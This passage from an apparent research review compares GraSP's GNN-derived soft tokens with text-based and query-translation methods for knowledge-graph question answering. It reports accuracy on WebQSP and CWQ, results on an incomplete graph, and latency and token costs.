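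Wang, Wang and Yu also tried three other inputs for the selecting model. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the system's first answer was right. The third column shows the results after they removed 40% of the triples from the graph.

| What the selecting model receives | WebQSP | CWQ | CWQ, incomplete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No soft tokens | 89.42 | 78.72 | 63.92 |
| Triples as text | 92.13 | 79.63 | 65.41 |
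| Triples as soft tokens, without a GNN | 92.41 | 80.15 | 66.02 |
| Soft tokens from the GNN | 93.63 | 82.58 | 68.57 |

Across all seven test sets, the GNN's tokens beat triples as text by 2.7 points on average. This is some of the best evidence that encoding a knowledge graph can add something to text. The evidence would be stronger if the paper made clear whether the researchers fine-tuned the selecting model again for each input. The paper also reports no test with tokens from the wrong graph. Such a test matters because Di Francesco and colleagues found nearly identical tokens for different questions when they ran a method called GraSP on G-Retriever's subgraphs.

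Other choices matter more than the graph encoding. Fine-tuning the selecting model raises the CWQ score by 5.4 points, and replacing GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-8B as the answering model lowers it by 28 points, from 82.58% to 54.58%. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the graph when a new system beats an older one that used a weaker language model, such as *GNN-RAG*, which scored 62.8% on CWQ in 2024.

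Systems that use only text remain competitive. On the incomplete version of CWQ, Wang, Wang and Yu also used GPT-5.2 in the main rival methods. The best of these, LMP, which has a language model describe parts of the graph in words, scored 64.3% against GraSP's 68.6%. On the complete CWQ, KaeDe and ChatKBQA, which translate the question into a formal query, did better than GraSP, with published scores of 88.3% and 86.4%. GraSP leads on WebQSP, but the answer key there has so many errors that a difference of two or three points means little.

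### Time and tokens

GraSP is also faster than systems that repeatedly call a large model. Wang, Wang and Yu compared their speed on questions that all the systems completed. Think-on-Graph (ToG) uses a language model to explore the graph step by step. The number of calls to the large model is in brackets.

| System | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToG | 3.16 s (2.2) | 11.76 s (5.6) | 17.51 s (8.3) |
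| LMP | 3.45 s (2.3) | 9.76 s (4.9) | 15.38 s (7.3) |
| GraSP | 2.50 s (1.1) | 4.75 s (2.2) | 7.60 s (2.6) |

GraSP also calls its smaller model 1.3, 3.6 and 5.3 times on average. It saves time mainly by having this model do the selection. A small model that read triples as text could probably save much of the same time, and a system that puts all its triples in one prompt would need only one call.

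Shirai and colleagues list the lower token count as a major advantage of graph tokens, especially for graphs with many edges. But their model was much less accurate on larger graphs when the text left out the edges, and including them eliminates the reduction in tokens.

Zhang and colleagues give no timings for Knowformer. Its graph adds no text to the prompt, but the program still has to retrieve the subgraph, score every edge and run the GNN for each question. It can compute the vectors for node names in advance because the encoder is frozen. The saving depends on how much text the vectors replace, which may be very little for a well-pruned subgraph, since the paths that *GNN-RAG* puts in the prompt can be under 400 tokens.
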